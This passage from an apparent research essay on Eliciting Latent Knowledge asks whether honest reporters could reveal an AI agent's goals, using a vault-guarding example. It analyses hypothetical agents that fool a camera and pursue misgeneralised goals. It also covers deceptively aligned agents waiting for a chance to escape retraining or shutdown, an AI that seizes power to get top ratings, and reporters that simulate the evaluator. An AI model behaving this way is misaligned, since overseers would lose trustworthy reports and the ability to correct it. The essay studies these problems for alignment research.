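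| Sign that the model knew better | Does the agent's goal fit? |
| --- | --- |
| The question is unambiguously about something "out there" in the real world | Unclear |
| The answer given and the better answer are very different | Yes |
| The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand | Yes |
| The model understands how people use the relevant words | Yes, if the agent is good with language |
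| The best behaviour in training depends on the fact | No |
| Some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact, and the model scores better because it does | No, for most agents |
| On this input, the model's output scores better than it would have if the answer given had been correct | No |

The agent's goal is "out there" from the owner's point of view, because the agent is part of the owner's world. A question about that goal is fairly clear if the agent has a represented goal, and much less clear if it has a bundle of habits. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar problem with people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. If these people ask an AI that knows about viruses whether there was miasma at a party, the correct answer is unclear, so Christiano and colleagues would not treat a doubtful answer as a compelling counterexample to an elicitation method. The word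 "goal" might be similarly ambiguous when applied to a neural network.

The next three signs cause less trouble. A safe diamond and a diamond on camera are very different outcomes, and the owner knows roughly what an agent with either aim would do once a thief covered the lens. An agent with a good command of language could predict how people would describe a guard who let a thief leave after the thief put up a photograph.

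The last three signs involve the training score, which is related to the diamond's location in a way that it isn't related to the agent's goal. If the diamond had been somewhere else, a different forecast of the footage might have scored well for the original predictor, so the best forecast depends on where the diamond is. The vault agent, however, is rewarded when people approve of the footage. An action earns the same reward whichever goal lay behind it, so the actions that earn the highest reward don't depend on what the agent wants.

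The predictor also needs an internal feature that changes when the diamond moves. But the vault agent may have the same goal in every training episode, in which case there is no change for a feature to track. The agent's reward model helps it score well by ranking its plans, and can do that without giving the agent any information about itself.

An agent that deliberately hides its goal does better on the sixth sign, because it earns more reward by representing what it wants accurately. But the fifth sign remains doubtful, because the actions that earn the most reward are still the ones people approve of.

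The vault agent may still know its goal, since Christiano and colleagues say explicitly that the seven features aren't necessary for knowledge. But the features do imply that a false answer about a goal will rarely count as a clear failure. A method could therefore survive every counterexample of the kind these researchers were looking for and still give the owner the wrong answer about the agent's goal.

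### The case for including goals

One reply is that an AI system's goal is another fact about the world. The agent is a physical machine, and its goal affects what happens in the vault. On this view, an honest reporter that has to say what is behind the door should not be allowed to make things up about the machine beside the door.

Christiano and colleagues give some support to this reading, because several of their own examples involve minds. They want to be able to tell happy people from actors trained to look happy. They also imagine that Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris". Normally he would say this because he learned it and is inclined to answer honestly. But suppose part of his brain has been replaced by a tiny machine that works out the answer and makes him say it. They think it would then be "unambiguously wrong" to explain his answer by saying he learned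 it in school. So even the narrow version of ELK can include questions about what someone knows and why they acted.

If Bob's reasons are within scope, it would be arbitrary to exclude the agent's goal just because it is mental. But there is another limit. Christiano and colleagues mainly want to know the causal history behind what people see on camera, and in particular whether it is the ordinary history people have in mind. If it isn't, they don't need the AI to explain what happened instead. They would accept "it just happened by chance" or "something beyond your ken", as long as the AI didn't claim that everything was normal.

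When the camera works and the agent stops a thief, the ordinary history is correct. The diamond is on the screen because it is in the room, and it is in the room because the agent stopped the thief. Both statements are true whether the agent wants the diamond in the room or just its picture on the screen. The answer depends on the agent's goal only if the owner also asks why the agent stopped the thief.

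The narrow version also leaves out some dangers that have not yet had any effect. Christiano and colleagues say they would not ask an AI to warn people that their neurons were full of tiny machines that could influence them but weren't currently doing much. They hope to deal with such threats by comparing many possible futures instead. The agent's desire for a picture is a similar danger, since it makes no difference on an ordinary night but would make a great difference if someone covered the lens. By then, the owner could get the same warning by asking the world question of whether the diamond was about to leave the vault.

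The opposing reading is therefore right that goals can be facts of the relevant kind, but it does not show that a solution to the narrow problem must reveal a goal before that goal matters. Premise 3 requires a solution to more than the narrow version.

### A formal definition of the problem

Friedl and colleagues give a precise definition, which makes it easier to see what a stronger requirement would involve. They describe an AI system's environment with a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with three kinds of variable. Chance variables represent facts about the environment, decision variables represent the agent's choices, and a utility variable represents the score that training rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent has access to that variable's value when it chooses.

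Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It sees measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, represented by the chance variables $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$. A fourth chance variable, $Y$, records whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, but neither the AI nor its developers observe it directly. The AI receives a question $Q$, chooses an answer $D$, and earns a score $U$, which is 1 for a correct answer about a measurement and 0 for an incorrect one. No arrow runs from $Y$ to $U$, because the developers can't base the score on something they can't observe.

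In this framework, a question asks for the value of one variable. The question "$Y$" asks whether the sun was shining, and the possible answers are the values $Y$ can take. An honest answer, as defined earlier, is the most probable value under the agent's own model, given what the agent observes. To solve ELK, a training method has to produce an agent that is both capable and honest about every variable, including those the developers can't observe.

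"What is your goal?" is not a question of this form. The diagram does include $U$, but the value of $U$ is just the score in a particular episode. Someone who asks for it learns that the agent earned a 1, much as they might learn that a footballer scored a goal without learning which team she wanted to win. The goal is the function that determines the score from the question, the measurements and the answer:

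$$U = f(Q, M_1, M_2, M_3, D).$$

The function $f$ relates the variables to one another and is not the value of any of them. Friedl and colleagues recognise the general restriction, noting that their definition also excludes questions about the causal structure of the world, which people may want to ask.

The agent's goal is also missing because the function $f$ is the objective that the developers chose for training, and the agent may have learned to pursue something else. In one proof, Friedl and colleagues consider an agent that does well in training but pursues the wrong goal afterwards, and they describe its model of the environment as correct "up to the utility function". Such an agent could have accurate beliefs about every chance variable in the diagram. People could then ask an honest reporter about all of these variables and get true answers without finding out that anything was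 wrong.

Premise 3 is false under this definition as it stands, because a method could solve ELK without making the agent answer any questions about its goal.

### Adding the agent's goal to the diagram

The obvious repair is to add a variable for the goal. Friedl and colleagues do not consider this, so the analysis here goes beyond their paper. Let $G$ be the vault agent's goal, which is either "diamond" or "picture". For simplicity, the agent's actions in the vault are chance variables that depend on $G$, and its answer $D$ is the only decision. The owner can now ask the question "$G$".

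Whoever draws the diagram must decide whether to include an arrow from $G$ to $D$. Friedl and colleagues assume that an agent is never mistaken about what it observes, so the arrow would guarantee that the agent knew its own goal. Including it would therefore mean assuming premise 2. Without the arrow, the agent has to infer its goal from other things, just as the weather AI has to infer whether the sun was shining.

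Suppose that the agent really wants the picture but has learned from people that guards protect what is in their vaults. Before considering its own record, it gives "diamond" a probability of 0.9 and "picture" a probability of 0.1. It then considers what it did on each of $n$ nights, $a_1$ to $a_n$. If each night's action depends only on the goal and the conditions that night, Bayes' rule gives the odds as

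$$\frac{\Pr(\text{picture} \mid a_1,\dots,a_n)}{\Pr(\text{diamond} \mid a_1,\dots,a_n)} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\Pr(a_i \mid \text{picture})}{\Pr(a_i \mid \text{diamond})}.$$

While the camera works, both goals lead to the same actions, so every fraction in the product equals 1 and the odds are still 1 to 9 after a thousand nights. By this definition, the agent's honest answer is "diamond", which is false, and it would be dishonest to give the true answer, "picture".

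Now a thief covers the lens, and the agent stands by. Suppose that the agent's model gives this behaviour a probability of 0.95 if the goal is the picture and 0.02 if the goal is the diamond. The odds become

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{0.95}{0.02} \approx 5.3,$$

so the probability of "picture" rises to about 0.84. The honest answer is now also the true one.

An agent with no idea about its goal might give each value a probability of 0.5. Either answer would then count as honest, because each is at least as probable as the other, and "I don't know" is not a value of $G$. Friedl and colleagues note that one could instead interpret a question as a request for the agent's credences. The owner would be better off hearing "50–50" than "diamond". If the agent's model contains nothing that corresponds to $G$, the definition doesn't apply. Friedl and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming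 that the agent and the developers share the same variables, and they ask what an honest answer would mean without that assumption.

Adding $G$ makes premise 3 true by definition, since an agent counts as honest only if all its answers are honest, including those about $G$. But the premise then guarantees the owner only the agent's best guess. The quality of that guess depends on premise 2, and the experiments on language models suggest that the guess will often be poor.

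### Whether a more capable agent would correct its mistake

One might expect a very capable agent to be right about itself. Friedl and colleagues prove a similar result for facts about the environment (Theorem 4.1). Under certain conditions, an agent above some capability threshold always guesses the true value of a variable, so its honest answers are exactly the true ones.

They use two football referees to explain why honest answers can be false. One relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, so he makes a wrong call when they are wrong. The other has perfect linesmen but thinks someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct report. Both referees are honest. The first couldn't have done better with the information he had. The second had all the information he needed but misused it because his model of the world was wrong, so greater capability would help him but not the first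 referee.

The theorem therefore requires that what the agent observes be enough to identify the true value. The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Let $\delta$ be a limit on the agent's regret, which is how much expected score it loses compared with the best possible policy. The agent has to stay within this limit under a wide range of changes to its environment, such as a wind gauge that jams and always shows "no wind".
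2. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that such an agent must have a nearly accurate model. Each probability in the model differs from the true one by at most some constant times $\delta$. If the agent were badly wrong about how things were connected, it would choose badly after some change.
3. Given what the agent observes, the true model assigns probability 1 to the correct value. The agent's own model therefore assigns it at least $1 - k\delta$, for some constant $k$.
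4. Once $k\delta$ is less than 1/2, the agent considers the correct value more probable than any other, and so its best guess is true.

Friedl and colleagues do not address whether the same pressure applies to beliefs about $G$. Their proof relies on mistakes reducing performance, and the result they borrow from Richens and Everitt applies only where the agent's utility "suitably depends on the world". Suppose two vault agents have identical reward models that favour a diamond on camera. One believes its goal is the diamond, and the other correctly believes its goal is the picture. If each agent ranks its plans with the reward model and never consults its belief about $G$, both will choose the same plans under every change to the environment, so their regret will always be equal. If both perform perfectly, no capability threshold can rule out the agent with the false belief.

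Step 1 is also hard to apply to a goal. It concerns how well an agent copes when parts of its environment change. If $G$ changed from "picture" to "diamond", the agent would be pursuing a different goal, and we would no longer have reason to expect low regret by the old standard.

Step 3 can also fail because the agent does not observe enough to identify its goal. If it has only the record of nights when the camera worked, it is like the trusting referee, and even with a perfect model it could only guess. Observing its own deliberation might help, but even an agent that is extremely good at guarding vaults may be unable to do that.

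The theorem also requires that the agent's decision not affect anything in the environment that in turn affects its score. Answering a question about the weather meets this condition, but guarding a vault does not, because the agent's actions determine where the diamond ends up and what the camera shows. Friedl and colleagues point to later work that partly extends the underlying result to decisions of this kind, but that work gives no reason why the agent would need a belief about $G$.

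Some agents need a description of their own goals, such as planners that use one to predict their later choices. But a wrong description causes wrong predictions only when the described goal and the real goal lead to different choices. If nobody ever covers the camera lens in training, a planner that wrongly believes its goal is to protect the diamond will still predict its own choices accurately. Developers could push the planner toward a correct description by rewarding correct answers about $G$, but they would first need to know those answers.

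### Finding the agent's own goal among others

Even if the agent has an accurate belief about its goal, a reporter might read the wrong part of the agent, because a good vault agent also represents many goals that aren't its own. To predict where a thief will go, it has to represent what the thief wants. It may also represent what the owner wants, what a human guard would want in its place, and what other thieves might try later.

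Suppose developers train a reporter on questions about an agent's goal, and the labeled answer is always "to keep the diamond safe". The reporter could learn to read the agent's representation of what the *owner* wants. Its answers would match every label and come from something the agent does represent, but they would be the same whatever the agent itself wanted.

A similar problem arises with beliefs, because the agent may keep track of what other observers think. Christiano and colleagues note that someone looking for a neuron that represents the diamond might find one that means "human thinks there is a diamond". They suggest that its relationships to other neurons might reveal the mistake. Researchers can also stage a theft that fools the human observer and see which neuron changes when the diamond is removed. To check a goal, they have to look instead at how the representation affects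 what the agent does, because nothing in the vault has to match the goal.

Showing that the representation affects the agent's actions somehow isn't enough. Suppose the vault also contains a painting, and researchers find an internal state that represents the painting as somebody's target. When they strengthen this state, the agent guards the painting more closely, either because it wants the painting itself or because it expects a thief to want it. A better test would offer the agent a plan in which it burns the painting. An agent that wanted the painting would refuse, but one that cared only about a picture of the diamond might accept, because burning the painting would remove the thief's reason for coming.

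The problem is harder still if the agent has several parts with different aims. One part might favour plans that keep the diamond safe, and another might favour plans that keep a diamond on camera. A reporter that read only the first part would seem accurate as long as the two agreed. When the thief covers the lens, the parts disagree, and the agent's behaviour depends on which of them prevails. Before then, the agent may not represent which part would prevail, so even a reporter that correctly described both might be unable to predict what the agent would do.

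## Inferring goals from honest forecasts

An owner who can't trust the agent's answers about its goals can instead ask for forecasts about the world, such as whether the diamond will be in the vault on Friday, or whether it would still be there if a thief taped a photograph over the camera lens on Thursday. If the forecasts are honest, the owner might work out the agent's goal from them, even if premise 3 fails and a solution to ELK may leave questions about goals unanswered.

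### Questions that separate the two goals

Many forecasts would be the same whichever goal the agent has.

| Question | If the agent wants the diamond safe | If the agent wants a diamond on camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If a thief breaks in while the camera is working, will the diamond be there in the morning? | Probably | Probably |
| If the camera fails, will the agent repair it? | Perhaps, if it uses the camera to watch for thieves | Probably |
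| If the guards leave, will anyone alter the camera? | The agent has no reason to | The agent might, if faking the picture is easier than guarding the diamond |
| If a thief covers the lens with a photograph, will the diamond be there in the morning? | Probably | Probably not |
| If the owner leaves a glass copy on the pedestal and takes the diamond to a bank, will the agent guard the copy? | It has no reason to | Probably |

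The last two questions separate the goals well, but the first two reveal little or nothing. The question about the guards is useful only if the answer is "yes", and even then the owner must ask who would alter the camera, because a thief might do it. A "no" fits both goals, since the easiest way to keep a diamond on camera may be to keep the real one in front of it.

A definition of intention suggests how to find better questions. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say that an agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were the outcome guaranteed under that action too. Their example is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still want the fire if the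 car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

To work out which outcome the vault agent wants, the owner can imagine that one of them is guaranteed and ask whether the agent would still stop the thief. If the camera were certain to show a diamond regardless, an agent that wanted only the picture would have no reason to fight, while an agent that wanted the diamond safe would still fight. The thief's photograph is so revealing because it nearly guarantees that the camera will show a diamond.

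The test can pick out a means rather than a final goal. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee and, on their definition, also intends to acquire the beans and to avoid being switched off. The vault agent might want the picture only because people approve of it. To check, the owner would ask what the agent would do if people were certain to approve whatever the camera showed. The agent's beliefs matter too, so if the photograph might fool it, the owner should ask about a night when the agent sees the thief leave with the diamond.

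This works only if the owner thinks of a revealing situation, the agent can forecast its own choice there, and giving the answer doesn't change that choice.

### Finding the revealing situation

Someone who had never thought of a photograph over the lens would not ask about it. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) describe a similar problem with a language model that adds a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes but gives safe recipes for everything else. A questioner could ask for forecasts about hundreds of meat and vegetable dishes without learning about the poison. Kutsyk and Zieliński argue that no fixed set of tests can reliably find such behaviour, because there are too many possible triggers.

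A broader question, such as "Will the diamond be in the vault tomorrow?", covers every situation the agent thinks might arise, but gives unlikely ones little weight. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a theft with a photograph, nothing else can go wrong, and the diamond has a 90% chance of surviving such a theft if the agent fights and a 2% chance if it stands by. The honest forecast is then 99.9% for an agent that wants the diamond safe and about 99.0% for one that wants the picture. The owner could easily attribute the difference to a weak lock.

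The owner could also ask the agent directly whether there is any situation in which it would let the diamond go. An agent that had already planned for such a situation could answer. Otherwise it would have to search for one, and ELK is meant to reveal only what a system already knows, not what it could discover with more work. Other AI systems might help with the search. Christiano and colleagues suggest something similar for judging possible futures, where two systems debate which future is better and settle their factual disputes by questioning an honest reporter.

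### Forecasting one's own choice

An agent may be unable to predict its own action until it has reasoned through the choice. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on a task that required it to cross a small grid, pick up a key and go through a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose one of four moves. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of only 0.35. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through. A reporter that read the model's preference at the start would often have named the wrong move.

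A model's knowledge of its situation isn't always enough to predict its actions either. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model correctly reported that a wall in the grid blocked a direction and chose that direction anyway.

The obvious remedy is to let the agent reason about the hypothetical burglary as it would about a real one, and then ask for the forecast. There is a mathematical limit on how much quicker than this a forecast can be. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, considers deciders, which are machines that answer yes or no within a time limit $T$. Suppose one method could work out what any decider would say about any problem, also within $T$. Number the deciders and problems, and let $f(d,k)$ be the method's forecast of decider $d$'s answer to problem $k$. One could then build a contrary decider $g$ that runs the method and reverses the result:

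$$g(k) = \text{NOT } f(k,k).$$

When $g$ is given the problem with its own number, the method forecasts $f(g,g)$, but $g$ gives the opposite answer. The forecast is wrong, so no such method exists. Any method that works for every decider must sometimes take longer than the decider, and this applies to deciders forecasting themselves.

This rules out a shortcut that works for every agent. The owner doesn't need one, because the agent may have a week to work out what it would do in a burglary that lasts a minute, and many agents are easy to predict.

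Some philosophers worry instead that people can't sensibly predict a choice while they are making it. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defended versions of this view. One of their arguments, which Rabinowicz (2002) examines in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, treats a probability as a willingness to bet. If someone offers the vault agent a bet that it will stand by, the agent can win by standing by. Whether it accepts depends on the prize and on how much it minds standing by, so its acceptance doesn't measure how likely it thought it was to stand by. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi claims more modestly that probabilities for one's own options play no useful role in deliberation. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the main arguments for the thesis and suggests several uses for such probabilities.

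The owner can mostly avoid this dispute. They ask about next Thursday's burglary before the agent has to decide, and they want the forecast for their own planning, not to help the agent deliberate. Someone other than the agent can also make the forecast. In experiments by Blandfort and Pawar, models predicted their own behaviour poorly, and the average measured behaviour of other models was a better guide (a correlation of 0.53) than any of the models' self-reports. But that average can't reveal what is unusual about one agent, and the owner is looking for unusual goals.

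### When the answer changes the choice

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), a philosophical essay, describes a machine that predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy as long as they don't see the prediction. When Bob sees a prediction of what he will probably do, he does the opposite. The essay points out that the machine could have complete information about Bob and still be unable to show him a correct prediction.

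This matters even if the vault agent isn't rebellious, because the owner will act on its forecasts. Let $p$ be the reported probability that the diamond will go missing, and let $f(p)$ be the true probability once the owner has heard the report. Suppose the owner sends more guards when $p$ is higher, so that $f(p) = 0.5(1-p)$. Then only a forecast of $p = 1/3$ is still accurate after the owner hears it.

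Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that training may not reward this forecast. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score for reporting what they believe, provided that the report doesn't affect the outcome. One such rule, the quadratic score, is twice the probability assigned to what actually happens, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities assigned. In the vault example, the expected score works out as

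$$3p - 4p^2.$$

The accurate forecast of 1/3 scores about 0.556. A forecast of 3/8 scores 0.5625, although the true chance of losing the diamond is then only 5/16. The exaggeration brings extra guards, who make the outcome easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate. They can design scoring rules that make the error as small as one likes for yes-or-no questions, as long as the forecast's influence is bounded, but they can't do this for questions with three or more possible outcomes.

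The owner can avoid much of this by asking what would happen if nobody acted on the answer. But giving the answer may also change what the agent does. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, gave 22 language models pairs of questions such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?", and supplied the model's answer to the first. Switching that answer between "yes" and "no" changed how likely the model was to say "yes" to the second question, although nothing in the conversation asked it to be consistent. An agent that has just said it would protect the diamond might become more likely to do so, or less likely, since the effect was sometimes reversed. Armstrong studied answers rather than actions, so it is uncertain how far this extends to agents. Asking a separate reporter, whose answers the agent never sees, would be safer than asking the agent itself.

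### Choosing good futures without asking about goals

Christiano and colleagues go further and suggest that overseers may never need to infer the AI's goals. Their narrow version of ELK, "narrow elicitation", would cover questions such as whether someone is alive and has eaten. The question "How good are the consequences of this plan?" is far outside its scope, as is any question that requires concepts people don't yet have, such as whether some alien form of life matters morally.

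They think the narrow version may be enough, because people can leave the hard questions to their future selves if AI systems keep them safe in the meantime. They turn this idea into a utility function, a way of scoring the futures that a powerful AI is considering:

1. The owner looks at the people in those futures to whom they could hand over the decision, usually versions of themselves a day from now. Using honest answers about what happened to each, the owner picks a favourite, $H_1$. For example, if locking the door leaves tomorrow's owner fed and leaving it open means a missed meal, the owner picks the one who ate.
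2. The AI predicts whom $H_1$ would pick from the same set of futures, given the same kind of honest answers. That person is $H_2$.
3. The process continues through a long chain of delegates.
4. The AI takes the action that, by its prediction, the last delegate would like best.

Each delegate in the chain judges only what has happened nearby, and later delegates have had more time to learn, so nobody has to judge the distant future from today's knowledge. Small mistakes could still add up, but Christiano and colleagues say that people already run this risk whenever today's choices affect who they will be tomorrow.

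Manipulation is harder to rule out. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a ten-second advertisement, devised by a brilliant marketer, that leads someone to devote their life to paperclips five years later, though no day in between looks wrong. The paper tentatively suggests comparing many futures that look equally good to the person now, including ones with different advertisements. If the person values paperclips in only one of them, the AI should distrust that one. The paper also suggests having someone outside a future judge it, so that the AI gains nothing by making the people in that future easy to please.

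### From an outside search to an agent with its own aims

The original SmartVault meets the three conditions for useful forecasts almost automatically. The search procedure supplies the situations by submitting each plan for approval, and the owner can ask the same question about every plan. The predictor takes the actions as input, so it doesn't have to forecast its own choices. If the answer is bad, the search drops the plan, as the owner wants.

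The fit is weaker for long plans, because the future may depend on what the same AI decides later. The chain of delegates needs answers to questions such as what the owner would say next week if the AI took one action now and another next week. Christiano and colleagues aren't sure it is reasonable to ask for such answers. They expect comparing possible futures to be fairly easy when an AI simply tries out many actions, but much harder when it has to reason about adversaries or "future copies of itself". Their main reason for hope is that any agent that plans far ahead must consider such questions at least implicitly.

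With an outside search, the utility function guides behaviour because the search is built to maximise it. But if the vault agent chooses its own actions and has learned its own aims, it may be able to predict every delegate's opinion without caring about any of them. If the owner vetoed a plan, the agent would look for another that served its own aims.

Developers could instead use the scores as a training reward, which is close to ARC's plan in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*. If the reporter were honest, the agent would no longer be rewarded for fooling the camera, but it might still have goals that differ from what the reward measured.

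Christiano and colleagues concede this in their example of Cakey, an AI trained to bake delicious cakes, which eventually seizes power and forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 out of 10. Their plan is to extract the knowledge that makes Cakey capable, have people with AI assistance use it to score possible futures, and train a new agent on the scores. They say the new agent might be deceptively aligned even if every step went perfectly.

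Christiano and colleagues' hope that ELK techniques would carry over to deceptive alignment applies here. They consider penalizing reporters for computing time during training. A similar penalty might count against a deceptive agent, because it has to work out that behaving well serves its purposes, while an agent that simply wants to behave well can skip that step. But they found that a time penalty doesn't reliably select the honest reporter, since a human simulator can take shortcuts, and a deceptive agent might find some too.

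They are also unsure how hard ELK will be for a learned system that does its own planning. This case might be easy once the simpler one is solved, or it might contain most of the difficulty. The hope is therefore a reason to work on ELK, but it does not yet justify trusting an agent trained this way.

### What the owner could still learn

Honest forecasts could expose a deceptive agent even if no method could make it state its goal. The owner might ask, "If nobody could retrain you or switch you off, would the diamond still be in the vault a year later?" An agent waiting for such an opportunity has probably considered what it would do, so an honest reporter would already have an answer to report. If the agent had never considered the question, it might need time to work out an answer.

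Forecasts are also useful when the agent has only habits rather than goals. "What do you want?" may then have no correct answer, but there is still a fact about whether those habits would stop a thief with a photograph. The owner can therefore use forecasts without assuming premise 1 or deciding which of several goals best explains the agent's behaviour.

If several forecasts point to a goal, the owner can use it to predict the agent's behaviour in situations nobody has asked about. That prediction is the owner's inference and could be wrong even if every forecast was honest. For example, an agent that ignored the diamond in every situation the owner thought of might want the picture or might want approval, and these two goals could lead to different behaviour in a situation the owner hadn't considered.

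How much this matters depends on how much freedom the agent will have. Sharvesh and Levinstein studied when it is rational to hand decisions to an imperfectly aligned AI system, and found that trusting it with every problem that might come up requires near-perfect alignment. A few dozen honest forecasts wouldn't establish that, but they might be enough for an owner who wants the agent to guard one room, can list most of the ways a thief might get in, and will ask for more forecasts before giving it control of anything else.

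## Why labels for goals are scarcer than labels for facts

Honest forecasts and direct answers about goals help the owner only if the owner has some reason to think the reporter is honest. In practice that reason will be a test record, mostly on questions about the world whose answers people could check. According to premise 4, a good record on those questions is also evidence that the reporter answers questions about goals honestly.

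### Perfect labels that don't settle the matter

Friedl and colleagues use an example to show why perfect labels aren't enough. Developers train a model to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer who is right about every piece of code in the training set. A model that has learned to recognise correct code gets a perfect score, and so does a model that has learned to predict the engineer's verdict. Their outputs differ only on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find, and she can't label that code correctly.

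Friedl and colleagues derive this problem from a more general one about goals. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of conditions that developers can use in training, and let $U$ and $\tilde{U}$ be two goals, written as utility functions. The training environment is ambiguous between them, as the vault agent's was, if the same policies are best for both throughout training:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}^{\pi}[U] \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}^{\pi}[\tilde{U}] \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}.$$

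Here $\pi$ is a policy, $\sigma$ is a condition, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the policy's average score under that condition. The goals diverge substantially if, under some condition outside $\mathcal{S}$, every policy that is best for $\tilde{U}$ scores very badly on $U$.

Their Lemma 1 concerns a training method that rewards $U$ and might produce any agent that is optimal under the training conditions. If the environment is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde{U}$, the method may produce an agent that competently pursues $\tilde{U}$ after training, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

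1. Consider an agent that pursues $\tilde{U}$ perfectly under all conditions.
2. Because of the ambiguity, everything this agent does in training is also optimal for $U$.
3. The method might produce any agent that is optimal in training, so it might produce this one.
4. Under the condition where the goals diverge, the agent does very badly by $U$.

The lemma depends mostly on the assumption in step 3. Real training methods do favour some agents over others with the same score, and the lemma would not apply to a method that reliably favoured agents with the intended goal. But developers would need a reason other than the agents' scores to think their method did this.

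Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to honesty. Let $U$ reward the answer that is most probably true, given what the model observes, and let $\tilde{U}$ reward the answer the evaluator would give. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the environment is ambiguous between these two goals. Training may then produce what Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, which is a human simulator whose evaluator need not be human.

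Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make mistakes in training, and its conclusion is stronger. Suppose the engineer always approves code that crashes when it receives an empty list. A model that has noticed this scores higher by approving such code than by flagging it, so *every* model with the best possible score is dishonest about such code. Random mistakes are less harmful, because the model can't predict them and may still do best by giving its honest opinion.

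### Asking a reporter about its own aim

The argument for a reduction is that we can learn about an AI's goals by solving ELK. Theorem 5.2 shows a dependence in the other direction, because the failure of ELK it describes results from uncertainty about a goal. To know whether ELK has been solved, the owner has to know whether the reporter aims at the truth or at the evaluator's approval.

The owner can't find out whether the reporter is honest by asking it. An honest reporter would say yes. An evaluation simulator gives the answer the owner would give, and an owner who has seen only correct answers would also say yes. If the owner thought the two equally likely before asking, they should still think so afterwards. It would be circular to trust the reporter's account of the vault agent's goal because the reporter had given a reassuring account of its own goal.

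ELK could still be possible despite the circle, because the owner could break it with evidence that doesn't come from the reporter's answers, such as a proof that the training method tends to produce direct translators.

One might also reply that a reporter needn't have any aims, since a direct translator could be as simple as a dictionary. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio makes a related proposal for much more capable systems. He compares the predictor he wants to build to the laws of physics, which have no preference about what happens to anyone. Developers would train it to estimate how probable statements are given a body of data, and would never reward it for the effects of its predictions on the world.

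The data could state a proven theorem as a fact, but would record a social media post claiming $X$ only as "someone wrote $X$". The predictor would have to explain why the person wrote it, and one possible explanation would be that $X$ is true. The owner could then ask whether $X$ is true, rather than what a person would probably say about it.

Bengio also argues that training would be very unlikely to produce a scheming predictor by accident. He compares this to a Go player who picks moves at random. If one move in a hundred is good enough and the player needs about a hundred good moves to win, the chance of winning is about $0.01^{100}$, or $10^{-200}$. A predictor that manipulated people towards some outcome would also need many well-chosen answers, so such predictors should be a tiny fraction of all possible ones. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* turns this argument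 into a formal bound, under assumptions about how training works and how rare dangerous predictors are.

If this works, it removes the worry that the reporter is scheming, but the reporter could still be a human simulator. A human simulator needn't scheme, since it may be an ordinary function that training happened to select, and Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems like Bengio's. The bound covers harms that take many coordinated errors, but "The agent wants to protect the diamond" is a single error that a reporter could repeat forever without any coordination.

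Bengio acknowledges that his proposal doesn't fully solve ELK. His predictor might have latent knowledge that it doesn't report, although he argues that with enough data and computation we could trust its confident answers. For the vault agent, it might answer "unknown", which would at least give the owner a reason to be careful. When asked what part of the plan might be hard, he said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of unobserved variables would drift from the words that name them. That seems a particular risk for a word like "goal", if the data contain many claims about what AI systems want but few established facts.

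### Two kinds of dataset

In both problems, correct labels don't determine what happens in unlabelled cases, but developers can get fewer labels for goals than for facts.

| | World questions | Goal questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form of an example | (situation, question, answer) | (model, question, answer) |
| A typical example | A clumsy thief hangs a hat over the lens; "Is the diamond on the pedestal?"; "No" | Agent 17; "What are you trying to bring about?"; "A diamond on camera" |
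| What varies between examples | The situation | The model |
| Cost of another example | Another episode, and a person to watch it | Another trained model, and a person who knows its goal |
| What developers lack | Labels for situations that nobody can follow | Labels for goals that arose by themselves in training |

ELK starts with a large supply of easy cases, and there are ways to add harder ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool a colleague who is watching. For example, the camera's software might have a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits number 9, while the colleague checks only for numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator knows what happened and can correctly label a case that fooled an observer. This doesn't solve ELK, because a reporter could learn to check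 for every weakness a person might think of and still miss the ones that only an AI could find.

An operator can label the episode because they chose what would happen in it. They can't label the vault agent's goal this way because nobody chose it. Developers chose only the reward, which the agent could earn by pursuing either goal.

A chess program's goal is easy to label only because a programmer wrote it into the code. Developers can also deliberately train a goal into a model, but showing that the model adopted the goal they intended takes further work.

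Careful labelling can't make up for the shortage of labels for goals. Christiano and colleagues propose penalising a reporter's answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better, so that doubtful cases don't harm training. This leaves plenty of usable examples for questions about the world, but people might not be confident about any goals that arose on their own, and the dataset would then be empty.

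### A goal that never changes

Even if the owner learned the correct label for the vault agent, the label would be hard to use. Suppose the agent wants the camera to show a diamond, and researchers record two features of its internal activity in four episodes.

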